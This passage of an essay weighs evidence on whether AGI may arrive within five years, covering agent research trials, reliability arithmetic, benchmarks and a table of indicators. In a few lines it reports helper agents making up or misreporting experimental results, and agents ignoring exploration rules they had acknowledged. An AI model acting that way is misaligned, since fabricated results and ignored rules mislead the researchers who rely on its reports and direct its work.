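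Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this by giving agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have found the answers online or seen them in training. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when tabular data has shifted away from the data a model was trained on. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

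Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing credit. It could use the web, start other agents to help, and send drafts to AI reviewers. The goal was to write a paper good enough for a top AI conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. Nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the agent software, to add the sixth day, and to ask for clearer writing. The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers:

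| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the ones the authors had first tried, but gave up on them too quickly. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked to build couldn't exist. A reviewer called the argument "proof by example". Both agents relied heavily on small, hand-picked or artificial data.

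AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the shifted-data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software. This time the model found a suitable real-world dataset, but its experiments were again too small, and it again made no new contribution. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

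Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the core team, as they disclose, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Nobody gave skilled people the same six days, so the trial doesn't show how much of the failure came from the deadline. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its AI research abilities.

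The result should therefore only slightly lower the estimated probability of AGI within five years. If agents in mid-2026 had an 80% chance of failing this trial when AGI is within five years, and a 95% chance otherwise, their failure lowers a 20% forecast to about 17%. Success would have raised it to 50%. Repeating the trial with newer models would be very useful.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

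Data from inside OpenAI cover far more tasks. Naam read the company's figures for the first half of 2026 as flat, while OpenAI said success rates had generally risen between January and July. The October figures support OpenAI's view that the agents are improving. But Naam's 16-minute horizon at 80% success supports his broader argument that, in Noahpinion's summary, AI still automates only short chunks of research.

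OpenAI also sorted its agents' work by type. All types grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Word counts understate planning, because deciding what to study takes fewer words than writing the code for it. The small fraction still fits the pattern in the two papers, where agents could carry out a project but were bad at choosing one.

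### Reliability over long tasks

LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate. If each step of a task has a chance e of going wrong, and the agent catches and repairs a share c of its mistakes, the chance of finishing n steps correctly is

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs none would finish a 500-step task correctly 0.7% of the time. If it repaired 95% of its errors, it would succeed 78% of the time. Better self-correction can therefore make long tasks feasible quite suddenly. In the trials by Kirgis and colleagues, helper agents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. It was much worse at repairing a bad research plan, even after reviewers had pointed out the problem.

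Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving work, expects reliability to take longer. He said in his October 2025 interview that each extra "nine", such as going from 90% to 99%, takes about as much work as the one before. The best reply is that software, unlike a car, can often fail and try again without serious consequences, though this works only when there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

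Results on professional tasks have so far been closer to Karpathy's view. On Agents' Last Exam, which covers work from 55 sub-industries, Claude Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On a Snorkel AI leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8% of 101 expert-written financial modeling tasks. On another Snorkel leaderboard, for software, the system with the best "strict solve" rate, 16.3%, had a "core solve" rate of 69.4%. The difference suggests that agents usually get the main part right but miss something else.

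Designers chose these tests to be hard for current models, and earlier hard tests saturated within about two years. How fast scores rise will therefore matter more than how low they are now. If scores stay near 20% through 2028 while the capability index keeps climbing, that would be strong evidence against a short timeline.

### Learning on the job

Karpathy's other main objection was that models don't keep learning. A new colleague can learn something from one explanation, but a model usually doesn't retain it after the session ends. A system that measurably improved at one job over several months, without its developer retraining it, would answer this objection.

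Nothing like that has appeared in public tests. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by Epoch AI researchers in which three leading models played a complex board game and kept notes on what they had learned. The models hadn't improved after 30 attempts. In the research trials, the agents acknowledged rules about how long to explore and later ignored them. One agent never used its only credit for its best review tool.

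ARC-AGI-3 gives some evidence on the other side, since a model has to learn each game's rules by playing. But learning a small game is much easier than learning how a company works. Developers could also get around the problem, for example by retraining a model every month on a customer's records. And some work may not need this kind of learning. Clark (2026) observes in *Automating AI Research* that AI researchers spend much of their day on jobs that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, which are already within the range of current systems.

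### Keeping up the pace

Sustained pace has the strongest recent support, because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, mostly thanks to AI. That pace would be hard to maintain if data-centre construction fell behind before AI became useful enough to compensate. According to *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, if the recent speed-up came from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning, it would bring the longer-run trend forward by less than a year.

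Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* lists what a person has to believe to expect AI research to become largely automated soon. They have to believe that much of the research consists of work such as optimising software and testing training methods, and that most of this work reduces to software engineering. They also have to believe that models are approaching high human competence, and that AI companies are sincere about their goals and honest about how much code AI already writes. The two rejected papers support the belief that models are becoming competent at engineering but weaken the idea that research is mostly engineering.

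Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, adds to Tadepalli's doubts about the step from automated AI research to AGI by pointing out that AI companies have increasingly concentrated on coding and AI research. A system trained mainly to build its successor might produce successors that are excellent at those same two things. This is a reason not to treat evidence that the pace of progress will be sustained as evidence that AI systems' abilities will transfer to other domains.

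### Who has to prove what

How much evidence a short timeline needs depends on the starting probability. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year of the next century gives it a 5% chance in the next five years, and needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 to reach even odds. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 collectively gave HLMI a 20% chance by 2031. Starting from there, a ratio of 4 is enough, which is strong evidence but not the extraordinary evidence that sceptics often say a short timeline needs.

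Sceptics don't always need to name an obstacle that will stop progress, though people with short timelines often ask them to. If the five claims have an average probability of 46%, each given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of AGI within five years is 2%, so several ordinary doubts are enough to produce a forecast that low. Someone who says flatly that AGI won't arrive by 2030 is claiming much more, and should say which claim will fail and what result would change their mind. LeCun's and Karpathy's objections are useful because they name abilities that researchers can test.

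Preparing for early AGI requires less evidence than predicting it. If preparation costs C and would prevent a share s of a loss L, it is worth paying for when the probability of the loss exceeds

C / (s × L)

Spending $1 billion to prevent a $50 billion loss makes sense if the chance of that loss is above 2%. If the spending would prevent only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 20%. The value of preparation therefore depends on how much of the loss it would prevent, as well as on when AGI arrives.

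Sarma and colleagues describe two ways this reasoning can go wrong. A large enough imagined loss can justify almost any precaution, and badly designed rules do harm that is hard to see, such as protecting big companies from smaller rivals. They prefer measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as government staff who can test AI systems. Mowshowitz takes early dates more seriously, but his standard for plans is compatible with theirs. He considers a plan bad if it would fail either with superintelligence arriving in 2027 or with it taking longer.

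### Tests to watch

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of developments that should make people revise the assumptions behind longer timelines. One is an AI system that can complete multi-week software projects on its own, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

AI may already have met RAND's software trigger for some kinds of project. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon on easy-to-verify software engineering tasks is about 20 times as long as the 12 to 16 hours on METR's tasks, or about six to eight working weeks. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Claude agents to build a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, that could compile the core of the Linux operating system.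 But the trigger doesn't specify a success rate or how easy the work must be to check, and most software projects have vaguer goals than a compiler.

For the research trigger, the only regular figures come from Anthropic's index, which stood at 26% in August. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) gives the index's March figure as 1%. A straight line through those two points reaches 50% in January 2027, and an S-shaped curve reaches it in October 2026. One company's ratings of its own work can't establish that AI has automated half of all AI research, so independent evaluators would have to confirm the result.

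RAND's team warns against treating such indicators as automatic tripwires, since AI has passed many impressive thresholds without any dramatic change in policy. It still helps forecasters to write down in advance how far each result would move their forecast. The thresholds below are illustrative, except for RAND's two triggers and the threshold for self-sustaining research, which follows from the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues.

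| Test | Threshold | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| RAND trigger: autonomous software projects | Projects that take a person several weeks | At least 16 hours at 50% success on METR's tasks (March 2026); perhaps six to eight weeks on easily checked software |
| RAND trigger: automated AI research | More than 50% of AI research | 26% at Anthropic, by its own rating (August 2026) |
| Unfamiliar problems: ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 100%, as people achieve | 62.7% (September 2026) |
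| Open-ended research: papers reviewed by the original authors | Acceptance in most of at least ten trials | None accepted in two main trials (mid-2026) |
| Real research tasks of four to eight hours at OpenAI | 80% completed unaided | 35% (October 2026) |
| Professional work: Agents' Last Exam | 80% passed | About 23% for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 |
| Learning on the job | Steady improvement over months without retraining | No improvement after 30 attempts at a board game |
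| Self-sustaining AI research | 15% more research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | About 9%, probably an overestimate |
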